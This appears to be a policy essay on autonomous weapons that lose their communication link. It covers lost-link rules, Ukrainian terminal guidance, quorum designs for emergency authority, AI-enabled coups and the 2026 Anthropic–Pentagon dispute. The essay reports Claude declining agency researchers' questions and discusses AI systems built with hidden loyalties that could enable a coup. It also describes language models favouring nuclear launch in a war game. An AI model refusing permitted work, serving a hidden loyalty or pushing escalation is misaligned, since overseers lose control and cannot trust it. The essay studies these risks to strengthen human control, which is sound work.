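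In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, this made the update due by early September. The update was still pending when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for tightening the directive's definitions, and no new version seems to have become public by early December.

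The memorandum sets two requirements that conflict when a weapon loses its link. Military AI must be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and nobody can do either while a weapon is out of contact. The government must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. That clause seems aimed mainly at suppliers, since it mentions contracts. If the Department also applies it to jamming, a drone that abandons its attack when jammed would count as a system that an adversary can disable.

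Other documents favour more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements could be true, since the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present. But human monitoring depends on a link, and jamming it would leave such systems acting unmonitored.

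The armed forces are also reorganizing around these weapons. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed a separate Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the officials planning the command had set themselves deadlines. Weapons may therefore reach units before anyone has decided what a weapon should do when it loses its link.

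### Britain, China and the UN talks

In a 2022 policy, Britain's Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement suited to the context, but accepted that people can exercise control either by supervising a weapon as it operates or by setting limits on its operation beforehand. Under the second approach, a British drone could in principle keep attacking after losing its link, provided that somebody had set suitable limits on where, when and what it could attack. The British and American positions are therefore closer than their wording suggests.

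In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five characteristics of such weapons. One is that no human takes part at any stage of the weapon's operation, and another is that nobody can stop it once it has started. If the ban applies only to weapons with all five characteristics, it would cover hardly any. A drone that its operator could recall until its link was jammed would probably fall outside the ban, although nobody could stop it during the attack.

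The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. The group of government experts works by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. In 2023 the group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the kinds of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Such limits suit weapons that lose their link because onboard software can enforce them without contact with an operator. They do not settle whether a weapon may choose a new target within its limits.

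The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026 on the elements of a possible agreement. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked for binding rules banning autonomous weapons designed to attack people and those with unpredictable effects. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further consultations on the subject, with Russia among the three opponents. No state can block a vote in the Assembly, but Assembly resolutions do not bind states that vote against them.

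### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made lost links an everyday problem. Both sides fly large numbers of small explosive drones that a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers on or near the target interrupt the signal in the last part of the flight. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

Terminal guidance is one way to let a drone hit its target even if its link fails. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks a vehicle on his screen. A small onboard computer then tracks the vehicle from one camera image to the next and steers towards it. At 25 metres per second, a drone that locks on from 500 metres away flies for 20 seconds without needing its pilot. Under the American directive it is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target.

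Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of Britain's Royal United Services Institute reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's piloted drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. The following month, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimated that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

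If each drone has a 15 percent chance of hitting, and the chances are independent, a unit needs 15 drones for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit. At 75 percent it needs two. Watling and Reynolds's figures suggest a higher hit rate without the guidance, since about 30 percent of drones reached their targets. At that rate the unit would need seven drones, so the guidance would still greatly reduce the number needed.

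Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial, and the higher rate deserves more caution than the lower one. Developers who sell guidance modules and officials who want more modules both have an interest in high figures. Units may also have given the first modules to their best pilots or used them against easier targets. The conclusion that terminal guidance helps considerably under jamming is safer than any particular percentage.

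Fibre-optic drones keep their link under jamming without delegating any decision to the drone. The drone unwinds a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands. Radio jammers cannot affect the cable, so the pilot can call off the strike until the moment of impact. The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range. Jamming does not by itself force an army to give up control in the last seconds, but keeping control this way means accepting these drawbacks.

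### Weapons that find their own targets

Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from around 1990, flies to an area, circles until it detects a type of radar signal stored in its memory, and dives at the source. A person chooses the area and the type of radar, but nobody approves the particular radar it hits. The Harpy doesn't need a link, so jamming its communications cannot stop it.

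Radars are unusually suitable targets for such a weapon because their transmissions identify them, few civilian objects emit the same signals, and enemy crews can protect themselves by switching off. But the weapon cannot detect whether a radar stands beside a hospital. The Harpy is good evidence that states accept delegation for a narrow class of equipment in a limited area, but much weaker evidence about drones that would have to distinguish soldiers from farmers.

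There are a few reports of weapons without a link selecting targets that are harder to recognize:

- A UN panel of experts on Libya reported in 2021 that forces allied with the Libyan government had used weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating troops the year before. It described them as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that any particular drone had chosen its own target or killed anyone that way. The head of STM, the maker, replied that the Kargu-2 could not attack unless an operator ordered it to.
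- Saker, a Ukrainian company, told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had attacked Russian targets on a small scale without a human operator. This is a maker's claim about its own product, and it had a commercial reason to make it.
- Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that the Russian V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself, and it described the computer inside captured examples. The hardware shows that the drone might be able to do so. It does not show how Russian units had programmed it for any given attack.

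None of these reports proves that a machine killed somebody whom no person had selected. Proof would be hard to get, because the drone usually destroys its own records when it explodes, and video filmed at the target would look the same whether a pilot or a program had chosen that target. The makers' claims also differ, since STM denied the ability that Saker advertised.

### When the enemy creates the emergency

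A lost-link procedure starts when a weapon loses contact with its operators, so an enemy with a jammer can trigger it at a time and place of his choosing. In the cases of nuclear authority, hospital records and hijacked aircraft, a user, a sensor or a third party triggers the emergency procedure instead.

What an enemy gains by jamming a drone's link depends on what the drone is programmed to do when it loses contact. Jamming protects the target if the drone flies home, and may let the enemy capture the drone if it lands. An enemy who knows the lost-link procedure can plan around it. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer later claimed that his colleagues had jammed its communications and fed it false satellite positions so that it would land in Iran, but American officials blamed a malfunction.

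The deterrent case for terminal guidance is that an enemy has less reason to jam a drone that will continue to its chosen target anyway. Deterrence is also an argument for letting drones choose new targets when they lose their link, because an enemy who knows they will do so may hesitate to jam them.

However, the threat works only if the enemy knows about the programming and cares about the result. He might even want the drones to attack on their own. A force that hides among civilians could jam a drone in the hope that it would hit the wrong people and discredit its owners. Jamming can also be unintentional. A soldier who switches on a jammer to protect his lorry may unknowingly cut a nearby drone off from its operator, and the drone's own side may jam it by mistake.

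Jamming can also affect many weapons at once. Suppose an army has 100 drones over a town, each with an operator who can refuse to fire. If one jammer cuts all 100 links and the drones are programmed to choose new targets when that happens, then within seconds every operator loses the ability to refuse. The drones probably run the same software, so if it mistakes school buses for troop carriers, many of them may make that error. A hundred human pilots would also make errors, but they would be less likely to make the same one.

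### When the operator cuts the link

An operator can also break contact on purpose, often because radio transmissions let the enemy find his position and shell it. A drone that needs no signals after launch protects its crew, and a force that is hiding may plan to attack in radio silence.

An operator may deliberately cut the link to a drone to avoid supervision. Suppose the rules require a superior to approve each target, but let the drone choose targets if it loses contact. An operator who expects a refusal can switch off the transmitter, and the drone will then attack without approval. The superior's veto therefore depends on the operator's willingness to stay in contact, and in practice the operator can declare the emergency himself.

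Investigators may be unable to tell afterwards whether an operator cut the link deliberately, because the log would show a lost signal, as it would after jamming or a flat battery. The same problem arises when a cryptographic trustee claims to have lost his key. Admiral Felt's radio failures in the Pacific show that accidental losses of contact can be so common that a deliberate one would attract no attention. It would help if nearby equipment had recorded jamming, although an operator who planned ahead could wait for a day with jamming before cutting the link.

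A senior commander can do the same on a larger scale by ordering a whole unit into radio silence before a ceasefire begins. The order to stop may then not reach the unit's weapons in time, and he need not disobey it because he has arranged not to receive it. The only reliable protection is to ensure that a weapon never gains authority by losing contact, so that he has nothing to gain from cutting it off.

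### Whether the weapon should carry on

The military argument for letting weapons continue after they lose their link is based on the expectation that links will fail. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American forces are preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons increasingly important. A force whose weapons aborted whenever they lost contact might lose to an opponent with enough jammers. The article locates human judgement in the decision to authorize force before deployment. On this view, losing the link removes nothing essential, because the responsible person has already decided.

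Supporters can add that armies have always used weapons that nobody could recall, such as artillery shells. The comparison is good for terminal guidance, since a drone in its last 20 seconds is much like a shell that can steer. It is weaker for a drone that searches for an hour. A shell lands within a minute or so on a place that somebody picked, while the drone attacks something its operator may never have seen, in a situation that may have changed since launch.

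The length of the delay before an attack can matter more than whether the link is working. Suppose that each minute there is a 1 percent chance that the attack becomes wrong, for example because civilians arrive or soldiers surrender, and that the drone cannot detect the change. Continuing does less harm on average than stopping only if a wrongful attack is not too many times worse than a missed legitimate one, and that limit falls as the delay grows.

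| Time since a person last judged the target | Chance that the attack has become wrong | Continuing does less harm if a wrongful attack is no worse than |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.3 percent | About 300 missed attacks |
| 10 minutes | 9.6 percent | About 9 missed attacks |
| 1 hour | 45 percent | About 1.2 missed attacks |

The 1 percent figure is hypothetical, and the true figure would be much lower for a warship in mid-ocean than for a lorry in a town. But at any constant rate of risk, the case for continuing weakens as time passes after the last human judgement. If the drone chose the target itself, no person has judged that target, so the case for continuing depends on how well people set the limits and how well the software recognizes what it sees.

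The legal objection is that attackers have duties until impact. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. An operator who has lost the link can no longer learn that either is the case. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts that attackers must take precautions.

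Defenders of autonomy reply that the law requires feasible precautions, and that a commander can take them before launch by limiting the area, the time and the kind of target. This is persuasive for a radar in a desert, but less so if the commander could have kept contact, for example with a cable, and chose a cheaper weapon. An objector may also ask why the army gave the drone an operator if the limits were good enough without one. The likely answer is that the operator was useful for cases nobody foresaw, and jamming does not make those cases rarer.

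The objection about control does not depend on the law of war. Each operator who can decline to attack is a small obstacle to a commander with an unlawful order, as the crews at nuclear launch controls are. If the weapons can choose targets whenever they are out of contact, the commander needs only someone to launch them. Supporters of autonomy can answer that soldiers have sometimes taken part in massacres, while a machine will not carry out an attack that its limits exclude. But the commander, or someone he controls, may set those limits.

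## Emergency procedures for autonomous forces that keep the veto

When a drone picks its own targets after losing its communications link, its operator can no longer refuse, and in an army or police force made up mostly of such machines, nearly everyone would be in that position. The force's emergency procedures would then matter more than such procedures do today, because few people lower in the chain of command could stop an order that the procedures should have blocked.

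### What refusal by soldiers has been worth

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution let a majority of the Assembly end martial law, so it could last only if the members failed to vote. Within about three hours, 190 of the 300 members reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end it. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag members out and that he had not obeyed. Yoon disputed this. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

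Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others could refuse. The paper describes three ways to avoid needing that cooperation. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people then deploy, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself. This is a forecast, since nobody has yet had such a force. But a coup might not need a whole army of machines, since in Seoul enough of them to hold one building overnight could have stopped the vote.

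An emergency path would help such a group by giving it control that looks lawful. Feaver and Geers pointed out that under nuclear predelegation, a commander who can act alone can also make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone below him. Soldiers who receive a strange order may still hesitate or call someone, but a machine that checks only whether the code is valid will carry it out.

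One response is to design the machines to refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that governments require AI agents in high-stakes roles, including government work, to refuse orders that break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An autonomous force designed this way might refuse more consistently than soldiers do, since every machine would decline the same unlawful order.

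Emergency declarations are difficult for machines to handle because they change what is lawful. A machine that accepted any declaration as valid would have helped seal off the Assembly in Seoul, while one that judged the declaration for itself would have had to decide a question of constitutional law on the spot, perhaps wrongly. Checking a declaration is much easier if the emergency procedure consists of things a machine can verify, such as the signatures of named people and an expiry date. The machines' refusal also lasts only as long as nobody retrains them.

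### Alternates in place of a lower quorum

Suppose that any three of five officials can release an automated force in an emergency, and that each can be reached in time with probability 0.8. At least three will be reachable 94 percent of the time, so the quorum fails in about one emergency in 17. The government could let any two of the five act, or it could keep the threshold at three and give each official two alternates who can act in their place. A seat would then be unavailable only if none of its three people could be reached, which happens 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³), and the quorum would form more than 99.99 percent of the time.

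Extra people also give a plotter more chances. If each person independently has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, there is a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.95³) that at least one of three people who can use a seat is compromised.

| Rule | Chance that a quorum forms in time | Chance that the rule is open to abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5, no alternates | 94 percent | 0.12 percent |
| Any 2 of 5, no alternates | 99.3 percent | 2.3 percent |
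| Any 3 of 5, with two alternates per seat who may act at any time | Over 99.99 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Any 3 of 5, with two alternates per seat who may act only when everyone ahead of them is unreachable | Over 99.99 percent | 0.11 percent |

Alternates who can act at any time make a quorum more likely to form, but they leave the system as open to abuse as a 2-of-5 rule does. The last rule is much safer because only one person can speak for a seat at any moment, so a plotter can no longer look for the most pliable of the three.

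This rule also preserves refusals. If an official answers and refuses, nobody may turn to his alternate, because the official was reachable. Three officials who refuse can therefore block the use of force. If alternates could act even when the official was reachable, a plotter could ask them after a refusal, and blocking him would take nine refusals, three in each of three seats.

The procedure then depends on proving that the official is unreachable. In August 1991 the organizers of a coup in Moscow cut the telephone lines at Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday house, announced that he was too ill to govern, and had the vice president take over. On paper they had met the condition for replacing him. If a plotter can cut off any official he chooses in one attempt out of ten, the risk in the last row of the table triples to about 0.33 percent. A good test would therefore try several independent channels,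 involve someone outside the group that wants to act, and let the official cancel the procedure if he reappears.

The test's main drawback is that it takes time. An attack on a capital could also cut off most of the fifteen people at once. Placing alternates in different cities and on different networks does more to prevent this than appointing more of them.

### Who declares the emergency, and what the declaration opens

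Whoever certifies the emergency should gain no power from it, which rules out anyone who commands the force and probably anyone the commander can dismiss. A panel of judges, or one that includes a leader of the opposition, would be a better choice. But the panel would still depend on evidence from others. If its members see the attack only through the government's own sensors and software, whoever controls those systems can lead them to certify a false emergency in good faith.

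The government can also limit what the certificate unlocks. Feaver and Geers think the case for nuclear predelegation is much stronger for defensive weapons, such as air-defence missiles, than for offensive ones. Defensive weapons are useful only for a very short time, and using one by mistake may do less harm because it would explode mainly in American and Canadian airspace, while an offensive weapon would explode on the enemy's territory and greatly increase the pressure to escalate.

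But commanders can stretch the word "defensive". In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground, which he presumably considered defence. A rule for machines would have to name the objects the machines may hit, such as missiles and aircraft already in flight towards the country, and exclude the bases those came from.

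Limiting the emergency path to reversible acts is also less safe than it sounds, at least for domestic forces. If a police robot blocks a door or detains someone for six hours, a court can later undo it, but in Seoul that would have been enough to stop the Assembly from voting. An emergency path for a police force should therefore never allow any action, however mild, against parliament, the courts, polling stations or the communications that veto holders use.

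Cyber defence makes the choice of trigger harder. Feaver and Geers argue that the speed of attack, the chance of surprise and the need for specialists led presidents to predelegate nuclear authority, and that all three have counterparts in cyber conflict. But American agencies are almost always under some form of cyber attack. An emergency bypass triggered by any attack would therefore almost always be available, and staff would soon treat it as routine, as they did in the Norwegian hospital. Defenders could have standing authority to block traffic or disconnect a machine, since those steps are usually easy to reverse. Striking back at someone else's network would still need the ordinary approvals.

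### How the path closes

The simplest way to close an emergency path is to let it expire. The machines could accept emergency orders for 24 hours after certification and then return to their ordinary rules. Nobody would have to remember to revoke the permission, which is the step that was missed at Ronin. Expiry leaves the force armed and returns control to the ordinary quorum, which can still order the fighting to continue. If the war began with a successful decapitation strike, the quorum's members may be dead by then, so enough alternates must survive past the deadline to replace them. A leader can also defeat expiry by declaring a new emergency every day, unless somebody else controls renewal.

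*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) suggested how a legislature could control emergency powers. The executive could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature could meet. Each renewal would then need a larger majority than the one before. Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001 about powers such as detaining suspects, so applying his scheme to weapons is an extension.

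| Period | Votes needed | Members who could end the emergency in a parliament of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None |
| Next two or three months | A majority | 150 |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 121 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 91 |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent | 61 |

The last column assumes that the percentages apply to all members, so absent members count against renewal. As the months pass, a smaller and smaller minority can end the emergency, which gives the president a reason to plan for its end. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which an emergency lapses after 21 days unless a majority of the National Assembly extends it, and any further extension needs 60 percent.

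American law is almost the opposite. A president can renew a national emergency every year without Congress's approval, and Congress can end it only by passing a law, which he can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued.

Requiring rising majorities to extend an emergency protects people only where the opposition holds more than a fifth of the seats and its members can vote freely. It could also let a stubborn minority end an emergency while the attack continued. This is less worrying for the control of force than for detention, because the government would return to its ordinary approvals and could still fight.

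The holders must also be unable to delegate their authority. Eisenhower insisted on approving any lower commander who received his nuclear authority, but by Ellsberg's account Admiral Felt delegated it further anyway. Parliament or another appointing body should choose the alternates, since an official who picks his own can choose friends. AI could make delegation harder to see. A minister who receives dozens of requests a night might let a software assistant approve the ones it classifies as routine. If three of five ministers use the same assistant, the force receives three signatures based on one judgement, and a fault or hidden loyalty in that program affects all three. Requiring each holder to decide in person prevents this, but holders may be tired and slow.

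### When nobody answers

If no veto holder or alternate responds, the default that best preserves the veto is for the machines to start nothing new. They could hold their positions, shoot down incoming munitions and finish an attack already in its last seconds, as a Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance does. They would not choose new targets or advance.

If an automated army stops when it loses contact with the fifteen people who share control of it, an enemy who knows this can stop the army by killing or isolating them. Sensors that detect the silence and then hand authority to the machines would remove that incentive, but they would reproduce Perimeter without its bunker crew. A less drastic remedy is to give survivors another way to reach the force, as China may do by sending officers to deliver orders by hand. Submarines that can retaliate weeks later also reduce the pressure to let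 an automated army continue on its own. A small country without such submarines would have a stronger argument for accepting that risk.

### Published rules and counted uses

Because the American predelegation instructions were secret, nobody outside the government could object to them. Feaver and Geers note that the government should publish presidential delegations of authority in the *Federal Register*, its official journal, but never published the nuclear ones.

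A government could publish who may open the emergency path, what it permits and when it closes, while keeping the sensor settings and the alternates' locations secret. Publication would unavoidably give an enemy some help, since one who knows that a rule permits interception but forbids pursuit can plan around it. It would be more useful to domestic opponents of a coup, who would know which orders are certainly outside the rules.

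Counting emergency uses matters as much as publishing the rules for them. The machines could automatically notify a legislative committee whenever someone opens the emergency path, so that this person does not control the record. A low count is informative only if there are still restrictions to bypass, as the Australian health records showed.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of who may set limits on military AI reached the American courts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense in July 2025. In later negotiations, the Department wanted permission for all lawful uses. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company asked for two exceptions: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

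According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that current AI systems were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and could not exercise the judgement that troops show every day. The Department's chief spokesman had already said that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but that no company could dictate how it made operational decisions.

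Much of the quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerned a hypothetical emergency. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if its models could stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that officials should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every draft of its contract language had allowed missile defence.

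The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) gave a similar account from a defence official, involving an intercontinental missile and a meeting in January. No independent record has settled what Amodei said. Albergotti reported that Amodei repeated the offer on missile defence when he met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February.

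The two versions describe different emergency procedures. If officials had to telephone the company, its employees would hold a veto when there was no time to wait for them. If the contract already allowed missile defence, the company would have no say over interception but would keep its objection to other autonomous weapons. The second arrangement is better. Anthropic complained that the Department's compromise wording would have let officials disregard the safeguards "at will", according to Fortune.

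On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Department would label the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the Department under one of them and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

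The other statute is itself an emergency path because it allows immediate exclusion on urgent national-security grounds. Hegseth both declared the urgency and used the power. Seventeen former national security officials argued in a court filing that he had announced his conclusion before supplying reasons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration urged it to refuse on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

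The appeals court's reasoning is directly relevant to machines that refuse. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), reports that the government had evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. The court found this fear reasonable and held that the statute did not require the company to have intended harm, though the dissenting judge thought it required malicious intent.

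A company that trains its model to refuse unlawful orders might therefore lose military work, because the Department can treat a likely refusal as a danger. The judges applied a deferential standard to one record and did not hold that military AI must always obey. But if a legislature wants machines that follow the law, requiring them by statute would be safer than relying on suppliers to insist on them.

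The court also worried about the supplier's power. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed government version of Claude, but the judges thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry similarly about hidden loyalties, which could favour a company's owner as easily as a president.

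Anthropic also did not have a veto over American weapons. By 1 May 2026 the Department had agreed to use AI from eight other companies in classified systems, so Anthropic's refusal withheld only its own product. Michael's view that the government, not a company, should have the final say is serious, since nobody elected Amodei. That view does not settle which part of the government should set the terms. Lawfare, a legal publication that Albergotti cites, argued that Congress should.

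### Attacks that leave no time

The strongest practical objection to a quorum is that the hypothetical missile may leave too little time to assemble one. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, in The New American, quotes Michael saying on a podcast that a Chinese hypersonic missile might leave "90 seconds to respond". If each of five officials has an even chance of answering within the first minute, there is only a 50 percent chance that at least three will. Calling all the alternates at once raises this to 98 percent, but it drops the rule that they must wait their turn, and the risk of abuse returns to 2.3 percent. Those who answered would then have 30 seconds to judge the evidence.

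A quorum cannot usefully decide such a case while it is happening, but its members can authorize machines beforehand to shoot down missiles within stated limits. This is predelegation, and members who agree to it give up their chance to refuse any particular interception. Michael argued that the risk was low because the interception would take place in space. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the military is working out procedures for different levels of autonomy according to the risk.

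That approach is reasonable, but some defensive weapons are much riskier than others. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. An interceptor fired at something in space threatens far fewer people than a battery near an air route.

The objection also applies to fewer decisions than its supporters may suggest. An incoming missile leaves 90 seconds to intercept it, but the decision to strike the country that launched it can wait if enough of one's own forces will survive. An emergency procedure that treats these as one decision removes everyone's veto over the strike because the interception is urgent.

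### Commitments on nuclear launch

Governments' clearest promises of human control over weapons concern nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use them, and President Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the same principle in November 2024. In February 2026 a senior defence official told the Washington Post that the Department's policy was still to have "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official added that no policy to hand the decision to AI was under consideration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

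Keeping one human in the loop does not create a shared veto. In the United States that human is the President, and nobody can overrule him. Blair also worried about the opposite failure, in which war plans and prepared options push a president into giving an order. An officer in Perimeter's bunker, alone with its sensors, would also satisfy the promise to keep a human in the loop.

Software that supplies the warning and the options could add to that pressure without breaking any commitment. In remarks published as the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quoted the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March that AI was "now integral" to his command's work. Kimball warned that faster operations could weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. In a war game at King's College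 London, many leading language models quickly favoured launching. This result is more useful as a reason to ask what advice a president would receive than as a forecast of what a machine would do if it could launch weapons itself.

*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, 2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Some could be drawn from the rules for automated forces. A government could promise that a second official who had seen the raw sensor data would confirm an attack before anyone presented launch options, and that loss of contact would never transfer launch authority to software. Other countries could not easily check either promise, but keeping them would still help the government avoid its own mistakes.

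### Leaders who ignore the rules

However well an emergency procedure is designed, a leader who cannot meet its conditions may ignore it and simply announce an emergency. With human soldiers, the outcome then depends on how many obey. Machines act only when their physical requirements are met, so the rules have to govern the leader's ability to use them as well as the authority to do so. If the weapons cannot move without three valid signatures, the leader cannot deploy them just by announcing an emergency.

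But maintenance staff who can install new software can also remove the signature check, so they, or whoever commands them, could authorize force without the quorum. Updates would therefore need the same quorum as the use of force, and probably a delay in which others could object. These requirements are a real drawback in wartime, when engineers may need to repair a flaw within hours. A repair that disables a weapon or limits it could safely go faster than one that expands what it can do.

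The leader might also build or buy a second force without the check. Procurement records and budgets would be the best warning of this, so a legislature has a reason to count automated weapons as well as emergency declarations. Dividing the force between services with separate quorums would help because a plotter would have to capture more than one service, but it would also make coordination against a real invader harder.

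Keeping a substantial number of human soldiers is the only safeguard that does not depend on software. It is expensive and puts the soldiers in danger, and soldiers have often obeyed unlawful orders. If there are too few to hold a city against autonomous forces, their refusing unlawful orders will not stop a coup, but they may still be able to protect a parliament long enough for it to vote.
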